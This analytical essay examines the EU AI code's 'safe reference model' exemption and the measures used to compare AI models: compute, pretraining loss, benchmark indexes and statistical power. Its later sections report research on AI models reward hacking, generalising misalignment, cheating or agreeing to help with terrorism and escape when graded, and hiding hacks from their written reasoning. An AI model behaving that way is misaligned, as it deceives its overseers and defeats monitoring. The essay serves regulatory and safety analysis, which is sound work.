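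The candidate's scores on relevant light benchmarks must then *all* be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If Anthropic claimed the status for Opus 5 with Mythos 5 as the reference, it would have to explain Opus 5's slightly higher scores on some automated biology tests. The benchmarks must also be at least state of the art and meet the code's standards for evaluations, which include strong elicitation. A developer would struggle to justify using a quiz on which every frontier model already gets close to full marks.

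The developer must also be unaware of any difference between the models that it could reasonably foresee would materially increase the risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. This requirement covers propensities, which capability benchmarks do not measure.

The word "known" creates a weakness, because a developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. The required evaluations limit this weakness, since they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Even so, a reviewer should check how the developer looked for differences before accepting that it found none.

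The comparison works in only one direction. Claude Mythos 5.1 could serve as a reference on misuse for Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with added classifiers. Fable would be a poor reference for Mythos, because its results could depend on classifiers that Mythos lacks. The code allows for this by treating each version as a separate model when developers make comparisons.

The models don't have to share a training history either. The final code does not require the candidate to descend from the reference model, although an earlier example framework from METR had a section on "safely derived models".

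Appendix 2 contains two margins with opposite effects. The negligible margin of error allows the candidate to score trivially higher than the reference model. The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model, which makes the comparison harder to pass. If the measurements are uncertain, the developer should therefore require the candidate to score clearly lower, and can't use the uncertainty to excuse a higher score.

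Two websites, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give a different version of these conditions. Both specify benchmarks for general and risk-specific capabilities but leave architecture and affordances out of the list of relevant differences. Zacherl notes that the official document prevails wherever the unofficial edition differs from it, and under the official wording a new tool or architecture is a relevant difference. A cautious developer can satisfy both versions by running both kinds of benchmark and considering the longer list of differences.

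### What the status removes

The status exempts a developer from specific duties, most of which involve outsiders.

| Duty | What the code normally requires | With the status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks | Not required for the risk the status covers |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and their written reasoning where available | Not required for the risk the status covers |
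| Regular Model Report updates | At least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required if all the company's models have the status |

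Even with a comparison model, the developer must still identify the candidate's risks, run its own state-of-the-art evaluations with strong elicitation, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. Its evaluators still need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. After release, the developer must monitor the model and report serious incidents.

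The Model Report must also explain how the reference model and the candidate each meet their criteria. If no outside evaluator took part, the report must justify that too.

Campos describes the companion models as needing "very few specific things", which goes further than the code's text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) correctly presents the rule as an exception to the duty to bring in outside evaluators. But it describes the exempt model as "already proven comparably safe", and "proven" is too strong when the comparison can rest on light benchmarks and the absence of known differences.

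Developers may also be able to save effort by using a less advanced method, if it can conclusively rule out a risk, or by covering several models in one Model Report, if readers could not understand one assessment without the other. The permission to reuse parts of a model's earlier assessments could matter a great deal. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a company develops from one large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so a company that fine-tunes an existing model may be able to reuse earlier results without claiming similarity to a different model. If the fine-tuning materially changes what the model can or tends to do, the company must update the Model Report and complete a new full assessment before releasing the change.

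The code separately exempts developers from its requirements for protecting a model from theft if that model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption doesn't depend on a safe reference model, and it doesn't remove any duty to test.

The status doesn't directly affect whether a developer must run a human uplift trial. That depends on the risk and on what counts as state of the art, because the code mentions such trials only as one example of an evaluation method. The status does remove the check by people who don't work for the developer. The developer itself judges whether the two models are similar, and those people might also have noticed a mistake in that judgment.

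The AI Office does not have to approve the comparison before release. Developers normally send it the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed justification for the comparison. The AI Office may therefore first see that justification three weeks after the public starts using the model.

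### When the reference loses its status

A comparison can become invalid after release. Suppose a company releases a candidate without outside evaluation because it resembles an older model, and researchers later find a way to get dangerous biological help from the older model. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference model, the company has six months to find another or to meet every requirement the candidate was exempt from, including outside evaluation.

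Six months should be more than enough. The code's example of a reasonable search for evaluators is a public call lasting 20 business days, and its suggested minimum for testing is another 20, so together they take about eight weeks. The remaining time allows for contracts, security arrangements and delays, but it also lets the company look for a more convenient reference model.

The company can't ignore the new danger for six months, because the code lists a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. The definition of "similar model" includes safe reference models. The company must complete the update within a reasonable time. If it concludes that the candidate's risks are no longer acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

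Whether the candidate is affected depends on why the reference model lost its status. If the cause was the failure of a safeguard that the candidate doesn't use, the candidate may be unaffected. But if a better prompting technique revealed a hidden ability in the reference model, the candidate probably has that ability too, and the evidence of similarity that supported its release becomes a reason to test it urgently. Finding a different reference model with good results would not remove that concern.

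### Older models and other companies' models

Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can become a safe reference model without the assessment that later models need, provided it meets the other two conditions. *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the systemic-risk category. These four models and Opus 4 were all released before the code.

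The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 is some evidence that models of that generation gave novices no large advantage. Public use also tends to expose common failures, but it is much less informative about rare catastrophes because very few users try to cause one.

If nobody has assessed the older model thoroughly, a comparison with it can show at most that the candidate adds little to the danger from models already available. This is weaker than showing that the candidate is safe, and weaker still if the developer has since withdrawn the older model. The exception should matter less as models improve, because fewer new models will score no higher than one from mid-2025, and it will mainly help developers of small, cheap models.

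Comparing a model with another company's is harder, because a developer usually can't inspect a rival's training or remove its model's safeguards. The code does not expressly forbid such a comparison, but it requires the developer to widen the safety margin to account for missing information. For a closed model, that margin could be too wide for the comparison to be useful.

Downloadable models solve part of the problem, since a developer can examine and retrain another company's model. But if that model came out after 10 July 2025, the company that made it must also have completed the full assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so their newer models may not meet this requirement. Even when the other company has signed, an outsider may not know whether it sent the report or what the report contains. So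 most developers will probably compare their new models with their own earlier ones.

### Small gains that add up

The permission to disregard minor increases is a problem when a developer releases models often. Suppose outside evaluators test a model that scores 60 on a benchmark, and the developer finds its risks acceptable. Each later release scores 2 points higher than the last, and the developer treats any gain of up to 5 points as minor.

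| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the model outsiders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62 | 2 (passes) | 2 (passes) |
| Second | 64 | 2 (passes) | 4 (passes) |
| Third | 66 | 2 (passes) | 6 (fails) |
| Tenth | 80 | 2 (passes) | 20 (fails) |

If the developer compares each release with its immediate predecessor, every one passes. With a fixed reference, the third release fails because it has gained 6 points. More generally, let *d* be the gain per release and *m* the margin. Release number *n* passes against a fixed reference only if

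n × d ≤ m

Against its predecessor, it passes whenever *d* ≤ *m*, whatever *n* is.

A fixed reference need not delay every release. Outsiders would test every third model, and if its risks were acceptable, it could become the reference for the next two.

Drift can also happen without any change in benchmark scores. One release might add web browsing, the next might work unsupervised for longer, and another might run more copies at once. Each change might be immaterial by itself, but together they could create a risk that the original reference model did not pose.

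A margin of 5 points is probably larger than the code allows, since a developer may disregard an increase only if it does not materially raise the risk. But if each new model could become the reference for the next, a smaller margin would only slow the drift.

It is unclear whether the code permits such a chain, though a literal reading may allow it. A safe reference model released after 10 July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, but the code requires that assessment for every model before it goes on the market. A developer could argue that a model has completed the assessment once it has met all the requirements that apply to it, even if an exemption meant that no outsider tested it. That model could then be the reference for its successor. Anthropic's version 2.2 ruled out such chains.

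The six-month provision supports the opposite reading. It refers to completing the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that a model with an exemption has not completed all of it. On this reading, such a model can't be a reference for another until outsiders have tested it. The code also directs signatories to interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A reading that let a company avoid outside evaluation indefinitely through small improvements would serve that purpose poorly. The stricter reading seems better, but the text doesn't settle the question.

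Even if chains are allowed, other rules limit them. Developers must define measurable risk tiers and apply them to each model with a safety margin. Suppose a tier in the example above begins at 75 and the developer keeps a 5-point margin. The sixth release, at 72, would exceed the limit of 70, whichever model the developer compared it with. But by then five models, instead of two, would have reached the market without outside evaluation, and the limit would have depended entirely on the developer's own measurements.

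Chains also complicate what happens when a model loses its status as a safe reference model. Suppose model C relies on model B, which relies on model A, and A loses that status. The six-month period clearly applies to B, but it applies to C only if B also loses its status. The problem with A may be reason enough to doubt B at once, but under the code B does not lose its status automatically.

A reviewer can avoid most of these difficulties by asking which model outsiders last evaluated for the risk in question, and how much the candidate differs from it in scores, tools, safeguards and behaviour. If a developer can describe only the changes since the previous release, it has not shown that the candidate is similar to a model that outsiders have tested.

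### Guidance from the AI Office

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked the AI Office to provide ongoing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office may issue guidance to clarify the code's concepts and will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on Appendix 2, but it chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the group discussed monitoring models after release and clauses that let a company relax its precautions when competitors release unsafe models. An earlier meeting covered forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting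 addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Neither account mentions chains of comparisons or how large a "minor" increase may be. A short statement that a reference model must itself have had outside evaluation would settle whether such chains are allowed.

It is also unclear whether any developer has claimed the status. A developer makes the claim to the AI Office in its Model Report, and the status removes the requirement to publish a summary of that report, so a company could rely on the exemption without the public finding out. If a company's published safety report mentions no outside evaluation, that is at most weak evidence that it claimed the status, because the code also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

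## Measuring how close two models are

The company rules and the European code both depend on how far a candidate is from its reference model, and that distance depends on what the developer measures. The developer can compare the computation that went into each model, how well each predicts text, or how each scores on tests. These measures often give different results. OpenAI's o3 is almost identical to the older GPT-4o on one of them and far ahead on another, so a developer that picks its measure after seeing the results can make many pairs of models look close.

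### Training computation

The simplest measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For an ordinary network, this is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can partly track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that while larger pretraining runs drove most of the progress, AI development was fairly transparent because regulators could follow these resources and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

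That works less well when companies improve their models in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Outside estimates of compute also tend to be wrong. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, had earlier reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

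Effective compute is meant to account for better methods as well as extra computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a natural way to calculate it, using invented numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. By extrapolating from smaller runs that used the 2025 methods, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The new model therefore has ten times the effective compute, a factor of 3 from extra computation and about 3.3 from better methods.

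The answer depends on what "match" means. If the company matches the models on text prediction, the result leaves out improvements from reinforcement learning that made the new one a better programmer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used performance on the relevant tasks, which counts those improvements but makes effective compute another way of stating benchmark scores, with all their problems. There may also be no answer, if the old methods would level off below the new model's score however much computation they used.

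### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

The model reads a passage of N tokens, and the tester records the probability *p* it gave to each token before seeing it. The loss L, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over the passage. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and lower probabilities add more. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 means that it gave the right token a probability of about 40% on geometric average. A recent OpenAI model's log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

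Developers can measure loss on any snapshot with little compute, and it changes more smoothly than most test scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But his article is mostly about why loss should not be the basis for a limit.

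Comparing loss between different companies' models is harder because the models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.1. The second model predicted the passage slightly better, because its total loss is 220 and the first model's is 225, even though its loss per token is higher. Dividing total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens makes the two models comparable.

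Loss also depends on the choice of text. OpenAI measures it on its own codebase, where a model trained on less code would do worse without necessarily being weaker. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Few companies will be able to do this, since it requires a competitor's permission and data.

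### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests slowing AI development by having developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

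Pachocki's main reason is that pretraining creates new general abilities, and the later stages mostly bring them out. GPT-3.5 had a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.99 and could hold a conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its model began solving open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. Benchmarks can only test for abilities someone has thought of, and they go out of date, whereas researchers have used loss for years.

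*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, reports that log-perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Kaplan's reply in December included Anthropic's own loss curve, but the most effective evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal and the Chinese technology site IT之家 report the figures. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

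| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of these gains. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

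Kaplan also objects that companies will have a reason to manipulate loss once it becomes a target. A limit on pretraining alone could also push them towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic's larger recent models have looked better aligned than its smaller ones. Kaplan would rather combine a capability index measured after all training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors working inside the companies.

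Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already listed four weaknesses of loss as a measure: companies' figures are hard to compare, it does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not capture the gains from reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest value it can reach. Kaplan accepts that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not an upper one.

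Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that a candidate model is similar to a reference model, but a clearly lower loss in the candidate is a good reason to doubt the similarity, even if the two score the same on benchmarks. If Pachocki is right that later training brings out abilities a model already has, the candidate with the lower loss has more left to bring out. GPT-4.5's mediocre index score reflects what OpenAI had brought out by then, and may be a poor guide to what someone else could bring out.

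Loss and capability have also not always changed together over time. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more useful. In 2026 the reverse happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR was puzzled that loss had suddenly improved without a matching improvement in Epoch's index or METR's own. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and slower progress could keep an improvement in loss from showing up in the scores.

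### How a combined index works

Benchmarks measure the finished model, which is the one that matters for release. Any single benchmark is narrow, though, and becomes uninformative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the second problem by borrowing a method from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. With a third number *a*, for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, the expected score is

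P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it succeeds half the time. With *a* set to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. A computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the scores. The estimates for two models with no benchmarks in common are still comparable if enough other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this stitching the benchmarks together.

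A small difference in scores can be misleading because the curve flattens near the top, where large gains in capability produce small gains in score. Going from 97% to 98% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. A developer that treats one point as negligible on a nearly saturated benchmark may be ignoring a difference that would be ten points on a harder one.

The index has no natural units. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 5-point difference is a quarter of the gap between those two models. The estimates are also uncertain by about 3 points either way. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9), which is too close to tell which model is more capable.

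*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, scores each model on a benchmark by its best result under any of the settings tried, such as different amounts of reasoning. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do. But the best of ten results tends to be higher than the best of two, so a reference model tested in many ways gets a small advantage over a new candidate. This error is in the wrong direction for a safety comparison, because it makes the candidate look weaker relative to the reference.

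### What one number hides

The index measures general capability rather than the particular danger that a severe test examines. *Frontier Lag* lists the index's five groups of benchmarks as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, none of which is about making a virus. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

A general capability score can hide a large difference in one area. Take two models with a general capability of 2 and a virology task with a difficulty of 3. The formula predicts that each will succeed 27% of the time. Suppose extra training on biology papers has raised the second model's capability in virology alone to 3.5. Its real success rate on the task is then 62%. If virology is one of twenty equally weighted benchmarks, the model's average rises by less than 0.1, which is far too little to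 notice. If virology isn't among the benchmarks, the average might not change.

Statisticians can estimate several capabilities for each model instead of one, which helps if enough of the benchmarks cover the dangerous field. For a release decision, it's simpler to skip the index and compare the models on tests from that field. The index is still useful as a warning, because a candidate that scores well above its reference overall has probably improved at something dangerous too. The developer should need strong evidence to conclude otherwise.

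### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even with the right benchmark, a developer can mistake noise for similarity. Suppose a candidate solves 58% of its tasks and the reference model 60%, with 200 different tasks for each. The candidate looks slightly weaker. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.049

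or 4.9 points. To find the largest advantage that the data leave plausible, add 1.645 standard errors to the observed difference of −2 points. The result, a one-sided 95% bound, is about +6. So the candidate may well be 6 points *better* than the model it appeared to trail.

When developers report no significant difference between two models, the models may still differ, because the test may have used too few tasks to detect the difference. For example, if each model attempts 200 tasks, a test for improvement would miss a real rise in success rate from 60% to 66% about two times in three.

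The number of tasks needed to rule out a given increase is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v / m²

where *m* is the increase to rule out and *v* measures how much the difference between the models varies from task to task. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of approving a candidate that is really better by *m*. The 0.842 gives two truly equal models an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test. For two models that each solve 60% of separate sets of tasks, *v* is 0.48. Ruling out an increase of 2 points then takes about 7,400 tasks for each model, and ruling out 1 point takes nearly 30,000. Few tests of dangerous skills have anything like that many.

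The easiest improvement is to give both models the same tasks. Much of the noise comes from one model happening to get an easier set, and using identical sets removes it. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, then contribute nothing to the difference. If the models are equally good, *v* is the share of tasks that only one of them solves.

| Design | Tasks needed to rule out a 2-point increase |
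|---|---|
| A separate set of tasks for each model | 7,400 per model |
| Same tasks, models differ on 20% of them | 3,100 |
| Same tasks, models differ on 10% of them | 1,500 |

Suppose both models in the first example had attempted the same 200 tasks, with 8 solved only by the candidate and 12 only by the reference. The scores would still be 58% and 60%, but the upper bound would fall from 6 points to 1.7. A reviewer can't calculate the new bound if the developer publishes only the two percentages.

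Repeating each task also helps, because models don't always give the same answer. If this randomness caused all the disagreement in the 20% case, five attempts per task would cut the number of tasks from about 3,100 to about 620. The total number of attempts would stay the same, but writing good tasks is usually the expensive part. However, repeating existing tasks can't show how the models would do on new ones.

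All these figures assume that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. If the 200 tasks are 40 groups of five similar tasks, and success on one task strongly predicts success on the others in its group (a correlation of 0.5), they carry about as much information as 67 unrelated tasks. With separate task sets for each model, the bound in the first example rises from 6 points to 12.

The European code's rule that the candidate must not outscore the reference on any relevant benchmark creates the opposite problem. On ten independent benchmarks, a candidate exactly as capable as the reference would match or trail it on all ten only about once in a thousand tries, if exact ties are rare. Developers will be tempted to widen the code's negligible margin of error until equal models pass. With a few hundred tasks per benchmark, that margin would be several points wide, so some models that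 are more capable than the reference would pass too. A better solution is to test both models on a larger set of the same tasks, and the developer should set the margin before it sees any scores.

### Predicting from smaller and earlier models

Before training the candidate, a developer can only estimate how close it will be by extrapolating. Companies have long done this for loss by training a series of small models and extending the curve. Observational scaling laws, a method from 2024, instead use published results from existing models. The method reduces the models' many benchmark scores to one or a few underlying abilities, then relates those abilities to training computation and to performance on harder tasks.

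In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some methods predicted the agent's score directly from computation or release date. Others first predicted a general measure, such as the single combination of benchmark scores that best separates models, and used that to predict the agent's score. The researchers checked the methods by backtesting, which means using only earlier models to predict the results of later ones, then comparing the predictions with the actual results.

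Good results in a backtest show that a method would have worked over the period tested, but they give little assurance that it will keep working if companies change how they make progress. One such change has already happened. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the growth that followed. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also began rising faster that year, but the speedup was 40% and started in October, so the size and date of the change depend on the measure.

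Small experiments can also mislead because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In his invented figures, using it is equivalent to multiplying computation by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Suppose a developer has tested the design only in small runs and plans to train a candidate with three times the computation of its reference model. It would expect 3.3 times the effective compute, which is under the fourfold trigger that Anthropic used for a full assessment. If the candidate were trained at the larger scale, the real figure would be 12. Testing the method at several sizes would show whether its benefit grows with scale, and a developer that has tested it at only one size shouldn't claim to know the distance between the two models.

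### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced two models nine days apart, and the trend in its earlier models' scores predicted only one of them well. The company had fitted a straight line, rising about 13.6 points a year, to the index scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card for Opus 4.7, it reported that this model was 1.0 point above the line, within the usual scatter. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend.

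A forecast based on release dates would have put the two models less than half a point apart, but the real gap was about 4.5 points. Mythos started a new family above Opus, which should have been a warning. A line through earlier Opus models can predict the next Opus reasonably well, but it is a poor way to predict a model of a different size or design.

It is harder to say whether Mythos was a single step or the start of faster progress. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 times, if the change began with Opus 4.5, to 4.28 times, if it began with Opus 4.6. Moving the starting point by one model more than doubled the estimate because so few models came after either one.

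METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the near-doubling mentioned earlier, drew on both unreleased and public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate and argues that the unreleased models make a single jump an unconvincing explanation. A jump and a faster trend may both be real, since *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. Outsiders can do little to settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

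The same reanalysis hints at how much two versions of one model can differ. Two of the internal models in METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different snapshots from the same pretraining. If that guess is right, further training moved the index by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. A developer would have a good case for treating snapshots this close as similar in general capability.

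In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer doubts that Anthropic's acceleration needs a new explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, a forecaster who looked only at Anthropic's earlier models would have seen no sign of the coming speedup, while OpenAI's record from the year before already showed that a company's rate of progress could double.

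## What similar capability does not show

If careful testing on the same large set of tasks shows that the candidate model performs no better than the reference model, that puts an upper bound on the candidate's capability. But the harm it causes also depends on what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, and which tools and permissions the finished product gives it. Two models with equal scores can differ in all of these, sometimes because of a training change that seemed too small to report.

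### Small changes in training

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained a well-behaved model on one narrow task, writing code with hidden security flaws. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Some of the same people later trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women. A capability benchmark would probably not detect either change.

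*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. An Anthropic experiment had suggested that learning to do this could also make a model misbehave more widely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* later repeated that experiment with openly available models. They learned to hack consistently, but serious misbehaviour appeared in only some of the misalignment tests. When the researchers added a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the model still hacked, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

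In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of them malformed or impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten, this "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that they would grade its answer and put a visible grader in its environment. An auditor who had tested both models only in ordinary conversations would have rated them equally safe.

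The bad behaviour spread almost everywhere in one experiment and stayed within graded tasks in the other. A developer therefore can't predict from a description of the training how far a change will spread, and has to test the trained model.

Giving both models the same training in good values doesn't remove the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, received "character training", which is meant to instil stable values, and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent the model from cheating on new tasks, whose tests contradicted the instructions so that a model could pass only by cheating or by writing code for the test cases alone. A developer that tested the reference model's behaviour after its last round of reinforcement learning therefore needs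 to test the candidate at the same point.

### When the written reasoning stops being evidence

Testers learn much of what they know about a model's tendencies by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. Training can spoil that evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

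According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The penalty probably caused the model to mention hacks less often, because in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned them about as often at the end as at the start.

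Suppose there are 100 hacks at the start, and the model mentions 89 of them. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there are 126 at the end, of which the model mentions 80 and does not mention 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would report a 10% improvement, although the total number of hacks had risen by about a quarter.

Released models have had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function (the part of training that scores the model). The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. This exposure doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything, but a developer who wants to compare two models by their reasoning should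 first check whether training put the same pressure on both.

A model's written reasoning can also become less informative without any accident. IT之家 reports that Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to.

### Misalignment scores for four Claude models

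Developers measure propensity directly, usually by having another model hold many simulated conversations with the model being tested and score its conduct. IT之家 reports the automated misalignment scores that Kaplan took from Anthropic's recent system cards. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
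| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These scores count against clearing a developer's weaker models by comparing them with its strongest one. Haiku 5.5, the weakest model here, has the worst score, so a good result for Fable 5.2, the strongest, would be a poor reason to skip the behavioural tests on Haiku 5.5.

The scores do not rank the models by risk either. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi repeats Anthropic's warning that the best-aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less, so it may do more damage in total even if it misbehaves less often.

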